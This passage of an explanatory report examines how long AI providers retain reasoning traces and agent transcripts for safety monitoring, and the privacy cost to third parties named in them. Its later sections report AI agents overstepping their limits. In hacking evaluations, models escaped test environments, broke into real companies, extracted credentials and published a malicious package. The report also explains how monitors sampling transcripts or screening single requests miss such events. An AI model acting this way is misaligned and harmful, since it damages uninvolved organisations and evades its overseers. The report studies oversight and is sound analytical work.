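# How long AI reasoning traces and agent transcripts may be kept for safety monitoring

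## What a monitoring record contains and how other people's data gets into it

Companies that run AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep records of what people ask of the models and what the models write and do in reply. They search these records for signs of harm, such as someone seeking help with an attack or a model taking an unauthorised action. Deleting a record early can mean missing signs that a later search would have found. But the records also contain personal data, much of it about people who never used the system, like the colleague who wrote an email, the patient in a spreadsheet or the friend someone wants advice about. Keeping the records longer gives others more time in which they could read or steal that data. How long to keep the records, and who should hold them, became a practical dispute in 2026, by which time AI systems were working inside people's mailboxes,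 files and company networks.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Providers often hide it or show users only a summary. An *agent* is a model that can use tools to open files, run commands, search a mailbox or send a message, and that chooses each next step itself. An *agent transcript* is the full record of an agent's task, including the instructions, the reasoning, every tool call, whatever the tools returned and the final output. A transcript can therefore contain a lot of text that the model read but did not write.

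The *monitor* is the program or person that checks these records. It may be a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible malware request"), a second language model, or a human reviewer. Monitors look for *misuse*, which is harm that a person tries to do with a model, and *misbehaviour*, which is harmful or unauthorised action by the model itself, whatever its cause. For example, an agent that wipes a database because it misread an instruction has misbehaved. *Scheming* is misbehaviour in which a model pursues a goal of its own while hiding it from its overseers.

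How much storage monitoring needs depends on when the checks run. A classifier that reads a reply while the model is still producing it can block the reply without any stored record. Other checks run minutes or days later over fresh records, for example to detect five requests from one account that are each innocuous but harmful in combination. A *retrospective review* searches stored transcripts for something nobody was looking for when the transcripts were new. It can cover only transcripts still within the retention period, which is the time between a record's creation and its deletion.

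### The layers of a record

A record has up to four layers, and a provider can keep some of them while deleting the rest. The raw text contains the most information. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows what it looks like for real work, using 635,886 coding-agent sessions gathered from the public pages of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each log contains the developer's prompt, the agent's reasoning, every tool call with its inputs and result, and a count of the tokens (word fragments) used at each step. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, so one short request can produce a long record of opened files and executed commands.

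A summary is a model's condensed account of the raw text. Classifier scores contain even less detail, giving only numbers for how strongly a conversation resembles something such as a fraud attempt. Metadata covers the account, time, model, tools called and tokens used.

Logs stripped of their content and aggregate statistics are enough for some purposes, such as studying workload, but they can't explain why an agent did what it did. Richards and colleagues describe an example of each. TraceLab is a collection of coding-agent logs whose makers removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release, and a Microsoft analysis of 13.5 million Copilot conversations reported only aggregates.

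Removing the conversation from a record does not make it anonymous either. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tested this with synthetic users and realistic agent tasks. It found that ordinary tool calls can show an observer who has no access to the conversation things about the user that the task never stated. A call to look up a clinic, followed by one to plan a route there every Tuesday, would be an obvious example.

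### Whose record, and whose data

This section refers to four parties. The user types the request. The customer pays for the system and sets it up. The customer is often the user's employer, but someone with a private subscription is both user and customer. The provider runs the model. A third party is anyone else whose data appears in the record.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. The *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. The *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf, as an outside payroll firm handles salaries for an employer. A company that gives an agent access to its staff's mailboxes will normally be the controller, and the AI provider will be its processor. If the provider starts using the records for purposes it has chosen itself, it begins to look like a controller too, with its own duties to the people whose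 data the records contain.

For example, a manager might ask an agent to clear an inbox by archiving the newsletters, dealing with routine mail and listing what needs attention. In one message, a colleague says she will miss Thursday's meeting because she is starting chemotherapy.

1. The agent calls the mail tool, and the tool returns the message in full. The log stores tool results, so it now has a first copy of the diagnosis, next to the colleague's name and email address.
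2. The agent works out what to do. In its reasoning it writes that the sender can't come on Thursday because of chemotherapy and that the meeting needs a new date. That is the second copy.
3. The agent calls the calendar tool to move the meeting, and fills in the field for the reason: "colleague in chemotherapy". The log stores the inputs to tools as well, which makes three.

The manager then reads a one-line report that Thursday's meeting has moved to the following week, with no mention of illness. Someone checking only the agent's final answers would conclude that the agent had been discreet. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests whether agents send data only to the tools that need it, uses a kind of audit log that would show the third copy, because it records the inputs each tool received.

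The colleague wrote to her manager and doesn't know this record exists, so she has not agreed to it and can't object to it. If a classifier flags the session for an unrelated reason, such as a phishing email further down the inbox, a reviewer at the provider may read about her treatment.

Consumer products raise the same problem. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that critics worried less about the user than about the other person in each conversation, who is not notified and cannot opt out. The paper proposes building consent controls into the messaging platform, which can notify the other person and honour a refusal.

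A provider that wanted to help the colleague would first have to find her data. Participants at a privacy hackathon in Dublin, whose proposals OpenAI (2026) published without endorsing them, described a recurring difficulty in telling which data belongs to whom when records mix several people, especially when someone is mentioned indirectly. In the inbox log, a search for the colleague's name would miss the second copy, which refers to her only as "the sender".

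### Personal data in reasoning traces

Researchers have measured the second copy more than the others. They usually call it a "leak", meaning that personal data appeared in text where the instructions or the norms of the situation ruled it out, even if no outsider saw it. Whether an outsider saw it hardly matters for stored records, since a provider that stores the text also stores the personal data in it.

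Most later studies build on *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 20 people, each with 26 data fields such as age, address and health conditions. In each of 4,160 prompts, a model was given one person's profile, acted as that person's assistant, and had to decide whether to share a given field in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table. The prompts instructed the reasoning models to write placeholders in their traces instead of the real values, but they mostly didn't. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained real private data, depending on which of the eight reasoning models wrote them. Even DeepSeek-R1, which followed the instruction most often, used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces.

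The same models disclosed less in their final answers, where they revealed a field they should have withheld in 5% to 32% of cases. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the one for traces counts any private field and the one for answers counts only fields that didn't belong in that situation. Green and colleagues also labelled 100 leaking traces by hand, and about three quarters of the labels were for simply repeating a single detail. For example, a model asked for the user's age would write the age down and then consider whether to share it. The second copy in the inbox is created the same way, without any attack or malfunction.

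In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to write a public announcement of an invented employee's promotion without his name, staff number or email address. The announcement left out all three, but the model's reasoning trace began by restating them. They also point out that developers commonly log traces, inspect them in dashboards and store them in analytics systems, so the hidden text becomes a lasting collection of sensitive information.

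*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best like-for-like comparison of traces and answers, because it searched for the same strings in both. Its 2,062 prompts came from real, anonymised chatbot conversations, with private details such as names and locations annotated. Six small open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were instructed not to repeat any of these details anywhere. Before any retraining, the models repeated them in roughly 80% to nearly 100% of traces and 3% to 49% of answers. The gap was widest for the larger of two Phi 4 models, which repeated them in almost every trace and about one answer in thirty.

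The profiles in *Leaky Thoughts* belong to the user, while *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tests whether models disclose other people's data. It counts reasoning as output, partly because logs may keep it. Each prompt contained three invented records: one for the logged-in user, one for the person the user asks about, and one for a bystander. In one setting, the model runs a hospital's patient portal and may tell patients only about themselves. With reasoning switched on, models from all four families tested put protected data in the trace but not the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely disclosed anything in its answers but exposed a protected record in half of its replies once reasoning was counted. A smaller Olmo model copied out protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to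 personal data. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

Closed models behave similarly when they show their steps. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, by placing 11 types of personal data in the prompt and asking for it back. The data reappeared in 52.3% of runs on average when the question was plain, and in 86.3% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both figures are high because the researchers asked for the data, so the 34-point rise is more informative. Monitoring gives the personal data in a trace another reader, and the paper's list of possible attackers includes anyone who later gains access to stored traces or logs through monitoring, debugging or review tools.

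The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning contains more personal data. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces with private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers became more cautious. Ahrend and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget raised leakage in some model families and lowered it in others. For whole agent runs, *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports only a weak link between the number of steps and the amount an agent discloses. A full transcript also includes what the agent read, though, and an agent that takes more steps will tend to read more.

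### What agents add

An agent's log can contain personal data even if the model makes no mistake. If the mail tool returns the message and the log stores tool results, the diagnosis is in the record, however discreet the agent is afterwards. A full transcript therefore contains at least everything the agent read. The trace studies measure how far personal data spreads beyond the tool results, where one would look first, and what remains if a provider deletes those results and keeps the reasoning. They don't measure the total amount in a full transcript.

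*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) studies the third copy, made when the agent passes the data on. It tested 15 agents on everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and other apps. For example, an agent asked to send a colleague the office supplies list might add personal items from the same shopping list. On average, the agents included something they should have left out in 67.9% of 117 scenarios, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios that lead agents to overshare, and they use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often this happens in deployment. Still, two customers with the same task and different models could end up with quite different amounts of personal data in their tool calls.

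Multi-agent systems produce further copies because the agents brief one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a second agent a patient's complete medical record, then returned a clean appointment confirmation. In the paper's tests, messages between agents contained sensitive data that the task didn't call for in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. The paper lists seven channels through which data can travel, including tool inputs, tool results and logs, but its large-scale figures cover only final outputs, messages and shared memory. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by late 2026, so the ratio between the two percentages deserves more weight than the percentages themselves.

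An agent can also write down a fact that was in none of its sources, by combining them. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. Together these suggest that the user is looking for another job, and the agent puts this in a report to the user's manager. Across 1,000 synthetic tasks of this type, four models with reasoning switched on stated the sensitive conclusion in 82.4% of traces and 81.4% of final answers. The conclusion appeared only in the trace in 11% of the paired outputs and only in the answer in 10%.

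The results for traces and answers were nearly equal here, whereas the earlier studies found large gaps. The instructions may explain the difference. Puerto and colleagues and Otroshi Shahreza had told their models to keep certain data out, while the main runs by Qiao and colleagues included no such rule. A plausible reading is that a privacy instruction keeps private data out of the answer much more effectively than out of the trace. If so, customers who write careful confidentiality rules will see the least private data in their answers, but those answers will be a poor guide to what is in their logs.

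### What laboratory tasks cannot show about real logs

Every percentage above measures how often a model repeated personal data it had been given. The researchers supplied that data themselves, except for Puerto and colleagues, who used real prompts but first discarded those with no private details. These studies don't measure the share of ordinary requests that contain data about a third party, which is needed to estimate how many people a month of stored records affects. Qiao and colleagues say explicitly that their benchmark doesn't estimate real-world frequency.

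Limited access to traces also restricts the research. Green and colleagues used only open models, partly because many commercial providers don't release raw reasoning, and Qiao and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 out of their trace comparison for the same reason. Outsiders therefore know least about the traces that the largest providers store. There is no particular reason to think those providers' models repeat less, but nobody has measured it.

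The few studies of real logs are small or come from unusual settings. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's work with coding agents and looked for credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. Strings resembling credentials appeared in 1,326 entries across 16 of 45 sessions. Of those entries, 44 were the developer's own prompts and 1,282 were the agents' messages and tool inputs. The study covers only one developer, and credentials are different from information about someone's illness, but the copying in the inbox example evidently also happens outside the laboratory, and on a larger scale than three copies.

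Consent in such collections covers only the person who gave it. The developers in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public set of coding-agent logs, had opted in to the logging, but the people they or their agents mentioned had not. Before release, the researchers ran software over every turn to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers. Masking direct identifiers can still leave details about other people in the text. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI system that helps people reflect, researchers scanned 17,930 turns of real conversation for direct identifiers and found none, yet the text still contained the names of schools and employers and the first names of participants' friends and family.

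## How long providers keep records now

Within 30 days, OpenAI and Anthropic delete most of what business customers send through an *API*, the interface that lets a customer's own software call a model. Saved chats, flagged records and many agent transcripts follow other rules, and some are kept for years. How long the colleague's diagnosis is kept therefore depends largely on which product the manager used and whether a classifier flagged anything in the session.

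### Standard periods

OpenAI's developer documentation divides stored API data into two kinds. *Abuse monitoring logs* help the company enforce its usage policies. They can contain prompts, responses and metadata such as classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. *Application state* is the data a feature needs to store to work, such as an uploaded file or the earlier turns of a conversation. For many features, OpenAI keeps this data until the customer deletes it. The same text can be in both, so it may still be stored after the 30 days end.

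OpenAI can keep the monitoring logs for longer if the law requires it, or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". OpenAI sets no upper limit and doesn't require a flag or a ban first. In its earlier public response to The New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI gave only legal duties as a reason to keep API inputs and outputs past 30 days, so the exception for harm looks like a later addition.

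Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, as it stood in June 2026, says that the company automatically deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers models released in November 2026, says that the company doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days' retention. Both can be true if Anthropic now deletes most traffic well before the 30-day deadline. But the same documentation calls 30 days "standard", so a cautious customer should plan for 30 days.

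The retention terms can also depend on where a customer buys the model. Anthropic is the data processor for companies that use Claude through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, and in the version of Claude that Google manages on Google Cloud, the cloud company is the processor and its retention terms apply.

Chat products work differently because people want to find their old conversations. OpenAI keeps a saved ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it and then has 30 days to delete it from its systems, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat does not delete files that the user saved separately. OpenAI can keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

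Employers also have some control over how long workplace chats are kept. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, ChatGPT saves business chats indefinitely by default, but an Enterprise account's owner can set a limit of 90 days or more. Employers can also delete conversations through a compliance tool, though OpenAI warns that the tool can't delete data that OpenAI logs internally for audit or security.

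Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps saved consumer chats until the user deletes them, and then for up to 30 more days. According to *How long do you store my data?* as it stood in July 2026, if the user consents to training, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy in its training systems for up to 5 years. Cutting the link to the user's account would not by itself remove personal details, such as a friend's illness, from the text. Deleting a chat later keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress or models already trained.

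If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer or business chat or session as violating its usage policy, the company can keep the inputs and outputs for up to 2 years and the classifier scores for up to 7 years. An older Anthropic statement, *Data input controls and audit*, allowed only 90 days for business prompts and outputs that might violate the policy, but already allowed 7 years for the scores.

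OpenAI publishes no figure equivalent to Anthropic's 2 years. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT but not the API, allows the company to keep banned content or accounts to protect its services from fraud and abuse.

| Provider | Product | Layer | Period | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API | Monitoring logs (text and classifier outputs) | Up to 30 days by default | Autumn 2026 |
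| OpenAI | API | Stored files, threads and agent data | Until the customer deletes them | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Undated |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Undated |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Banned content and accounts | Longer, with no figure | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
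| Anthropic | Claude for Work | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | De-identified copy, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Managed Agents (agents that Anthropic hosts) | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them | November 2026 |
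| Anthropic | Claude Code and Cowork on employees' computers | Session transcripts that the employer can retrieve | 6 years by default | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Consumer and business products | Flagged inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years | June–July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Consumer and business products | Classifier scores of flagged chats | Up to 7 years | June–July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Consumer and business products | Data sent with user feedback | 5 years | June–July 2026 |

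### What one flag does to a record

Tiered retention is a compromise in which the provider keeps all records briefly, those that look suspicious for longer, and scores the longest, presumably because a score reveals much less than a conversation. In its older statement, Anthropic said it might also use flagged consumer conversations to improve detection, including by training models for its trust and safety team.

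Suppose the agent cleared the manager's inbox on 1 December 2026 through Anthropic's API, on the standard terms. The colleague's message about chemotherapy is part of the session's inputs, because the text a mail tool returns goes back to the model as input. Unless the session is flagged, Anthropic deletes it by 31 December. But if a classifier mistakes a phishing email further down the inbox for the manager's own attempt at fraud, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs until December 2028 and the scores until December 2033. The longer period applies to the whole chat or session, so Anthropic may keep the message about chemotherapy as well as the phishing email.

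An automated flag is enough to trigger the longer retention period, even if it is mistaken. Anthropic doesn't promise in its retention terms to delete the session earlier if a reviewer later clears it, though "up to" 2 years leaves the company free to do so. The manager might eventually learn of the flag if it led to a warning or a suspension, but the colleague would not.

False flags can easily outnumber correct ones when real misuse is rare. In an invented example, a provider handles a million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches all 100 but also flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. It would flag about 1,100 sessions a day, about 1,000 of them harmless. If the provider kept each flagged session for the full 2 years, it would eventually hold about 730,000 harmless ones at any time, on top of the roughly 30 million sessions from the past month. The false-positive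 rate therefore matters for privacy as well as for the reviewers' workload.

### Stored files and agent transcripts

Hosted agents tend to leave longer-lived records than single requests because they need to resume earlier work. For OpenAI's agent and thread API features, monitoring logs expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps threads (stored conversations that an agent can return to) and similar objects indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, and removes them from its servers 30 days after deletion. If the inbox agent kept its work in a thread, the colleague's message would outlast the monitoring log even if nobody had flagged anything.

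Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents that it hosts until the customer deletes them. Customers who host their own agents store the transcripts themselves. Files last until they are deleted or reach an expiry date set by the customer. Data in the containers where Claude runs code lasts up to 30 days.

The longest default retention period for complete transcripts is 6 years. It applies to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, when employees run them on their own machines under a company account. Employers can set a different finite period. Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default period. Employers retrieve these transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, so Anthropic evidently keeps them more for employers' audits than for its own search for misuse. An ordinary transcript from one of these tools can be kept three times as long as a flagged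 API exchange.

Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI kept chats, browsing history and screenshots from Operator, its web-browsing agent, for up to 90 days after users deleted them, compared with 30 days for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the difference was needed to ensure safety and combat misuse, according to *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*.

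OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and kept the 90-day retention period, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* confirms. OpenAI has now withdrawn ChatGPT agent as well and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives no retention period for what this browser records. It refers users to their general data settings and adds that sign-ins last until they expire or the user clears them. Users follow these tasks in a ChatGPT conversation, so the 30-day rule for deleted chats may well apply to the conversation. Neither this guidance nor OpenAI's general guidance on chats specifies whether that rule also covers screenshots and browsing history, to which OpenAI previously applied the 90-day period.

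The periods above apply to customers' records. AI companies also use agents for their own work, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists close monitoring of behaviour among the measures for internal deployment. Customers' deletion settings don't affect the transcripts of these internal agents.

### Exceptions to zero data retention

Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI promises this to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers get ZDR. OpenAI also offers a weaker option called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs but still allows the storage that features require.

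Suspected child abuse images are the clearest exception. OpenAI scans image and file inputs when they arrive, and if its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review, even under ZDR. The classifier could wrongly flag a photo of a child's rash that a parent sent to an AI medical assistant, and a stranger would then review it.

The two companies treat suspicious text differently. Under Anthropic's standard ZDR terms, now called Legacy ZDR, the company may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to 2 years. In the inbox example, a ZDR contract would prevent the ordinary 30-day retention of the colleague's data, but the data could still be kept because of the mistaken flag. OpenAI's documentation has no such general exception for text. The company can withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate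 or prevent "severe risk activity". It has to notify the customer in writing first, and may then retain and review the content that its classifiers flag.

Customers can also use features that zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover without realizing it. Anthropic's arrangement excludes stored files, batches of requests that run later, and code that Claude executes on Anthropic's servers, but in most cases the API still accepts these requests. OpenAI likewise warns that ineligible features may store data even when ZDR is on. A developer who adds file storage to a working product could therefore lose ZDR for those files without seeing an error message. Data that an agent sends to another company's tools is subject to that company's terms.

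Some storage is too brief to matter much for monitoring. OpenAI's background mode, which lets a customer collect a slow response later, keeps the response for roughly 10 minutes. OpenAI's cache can hold encrypted intermediate data from a prompt for up to 24 hours so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is mostly unavailable for hosted agents. OpenAI's agent and thread features aren't eligible, and neither are Anthropic's Managed Agents unless the customer hosts them. So a single question to a model can get zero retention, but a hosted agent's long task across someone's mailbox can't, even though the task collects far more about other people. Developers can avoid this by running the agent on their own systems and calling the model one request at a time, and they then hold the transcript themselves.

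Retention also depends on the model. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, while OpenAI has tested a way to monitor its own that preserves zero data retention (ZDR), according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

Retention terms usually refer to "inputs and outputs" or "prompts and responses", which may or may not include hidden reasoning. This matters because models repeat personal data in their reasoning traces much more often than in their answers. OpenAI's API documentation doesn't say whether reasoning counts as part of a response, so it is unclear whether the 30-day limit covers it.

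Anthropic is clearer about reasoning traces, but only under zero data retention (ZDR). Its list of ZDR-eligible features includes "thinking", its word for reasoning, so under ZDR the company does not store the trace after returning the reply. Without ZDR, Anthropic probably keeps traces for 30 days like any other output, and for up to 2 years if a classifier flags the session. It defines conversation content as prompts and Claude's outputs, and it would be strange for a trace to count as content only under ZDR. However, Anthropic's two retention articles, for businesses and for consumers, don't state this.

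Customers can't always see the full record of an agent's work. OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT agent showed employers the conversations but not the agent's individual actions or chain of thought.

ZDR creates a technical problem here. A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning, for instance to remember why it opened a file, but the provider has promised not to store it and doesn't want the customer to read it. OpenAI's solution is to have the customer store the reasoning in encrypted form. A passage from its API reference, quoted in the developer forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, describes the option. In practice it works like this:

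1. The customer's software sends a request and asks OpenAI to include the encrypted reasoning in the reply.
2. The model reasons and answers. OpenAI returns the answer along with a block of encrypted text that contains the reasoning.
3. The software saves the block and sends it back with the next request.
4. OpenAI decrypts the block, and the model continues with its earlier reasoning available.

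The reasoning has therefore moved to the customer's systems, where it lasts as long as the customer keeps the block. If the inbox agent worked this way, the second copy of the colleague's diagnosis would be in her employer's files, in a form the employer couldn't read. The employer could delete the whole block, but couldn't check whether it mentioned her or remove only the part about her.

The protection also depends on the provider's keys. Summarised Essays' *Let's Talk About Encrypted Reasoning* (2026), a digest of a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes the encrypted reasoning blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic send to customers. Green found that a block from one session still worked when sent from a different account or to a different model, which implies that a single key protects everyone's reasoning. If so, anyone who stole the key could read any block a customer had saved,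 even if the provider had kept nothing from that session.

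## How much history detection needs

Thirty days of records is more than enough for some kinds of detection and far too little for others. A monitor that follows an agent through one task needs hours or days of history. Linking one person's requests across separate sessions can require weeks or months. A retrospective review may need transcripts of any age. In Anthropic's July 2026 review, some transcripts were about three months old.

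### Following one long task

An agent can work on one assignment for more than a day, and the reason for a harmful step may appear much earlier in the transcript. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models, while taking hacking tests, reached the real internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

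In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish a malicious software package, but it didn't succeed until around action 1,400. In between, it spent hundreds of actions trying to get the email account and phone number it needed to register. Soon after deciding, it had written that uploading the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. A monitor that read only the last hundred actions before publication would miss both the decision and that passage.

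The earlier parts of the other transcripts matter too, because they record events that someone who read only the attack would miss. In one run, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's assigned target after 24 hours. The model discovered this nearly 300 actions before it began breaking into neighbouring machines, which belonged to strangers. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

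This kind of monitoring needs the complete transcript, but only until a monitor has checked it. If the check runs when the task ends, a few days of storage is enough. The agent's working text can't substitute for a log, because on long tasks the agent's software periodically replaces older text with a summary, and only the log keeps the original wording. This summarizing, called *compaction*, happened twice in the Mythos 5 run.

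### Linking requests across sessions and accounts

Anthropic's main argument for looking beyond single requests is that requests that look harmless individually can add up to an attack. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the company's older safeguards for customers with zero data retention screen each request separately, so they can miss such attacks.

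The company's standard example comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese-speaking group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations, including health care, energy and finance companies and agencies of several governments. The group, whose operators included two undergraduates, took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

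The group looked for flaws in security products, surveyed foreign government networks and collected public documents, all at the same time. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions so that the next session could resume where the last one had stopped. Any one agent might only have been analysing a program or summarising a public document, which many legitimate users also ask for, so the operation is much easier to recognise from several sessions together.

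The most recent 30 days of records may contain enough of the pattern for a provider to notice a campaign that is still going on. The group can keep its own campaign files for as long as it likes, but a provider with a 30-day retention period loses the older records it needs to work out how far the campaign went, including which of the 50 organisations to warn and what the group took from each.

Anthropic doesn't say how long GTG-10007 was active or how far back its investigators had to read, so the case isn't evidence that 30 days would have been too short. The same report does give lengths for some other operations. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days. Another used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack further victims, and a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Thirty days of logs would cover the whole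 four-day campaign if someone investigated within about 26 days of its end. For the three-week campaign, they would have about nine days, and for the month-long one they would have to start almost at once.

Stolen keys also spread one person's activity over several accounts. The activist's software rotated between keys, which mixed the attack traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. No single owner could have reconstructed the campaign from their own logs. The provider could, but only for customers whose records it still held.

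Linking doesn't always require the text of conversations, though. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one account because the sites shared hosting. Tiered retention could help here too, if a provider deleted conversations after 30 days but kept account details and network addresses for longer. But investigators may not know which details to keep until they have recognised the pattern.

### The review of July 2026

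Sometimes the reason to search records comes from outside, long after they were made. A tip from an investigative group first led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In July 2026 a competitor's accident prompted another search. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

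Anthropic ran similar tests and then checked whether Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. In these *capture-the-flag* exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

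The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for up to an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
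- The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

The earliest incidents happened in April, so they were between 84 and 113 days old when Anthropic began its review on 23 July. A 30-day retention period would have erased their transcripts weeks before the review. A 90-day period would have saved them only if the incidents happened on or after 24 April.

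If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts, the April break-ins might never have been discovered. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. By then the April activity was 88 to 117 days old, so a victim that kept its own network logs for 90 days might have had little left to check. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the company whose model caused the harm also held the main evidence.

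### Why nobody looked earlier

Anthropic had the transcripts for months before it found the incidents, but it found all three within a day of starting the review, so neither storage nor search speed caused the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

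Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic doesn't state the size of its sample, but a reviewer who checked a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Lowenstein Sandler makes the general point that "Retention is a precondition, not control." If Anthropic had checked every run within a week, a 30-day retention period would have been long enough to find the April incidents, and Anthropic might have prevented some of the later ones.

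Since then, Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended its checks of stored transcripts to most other internal use of its frontier agents. These changes should shorten the delay in detecting problems Anthropic knows to look for, but they help less with problems nobody has thought of yet, which are the main reason to keep old transcripts.

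### The incident that the first search missed

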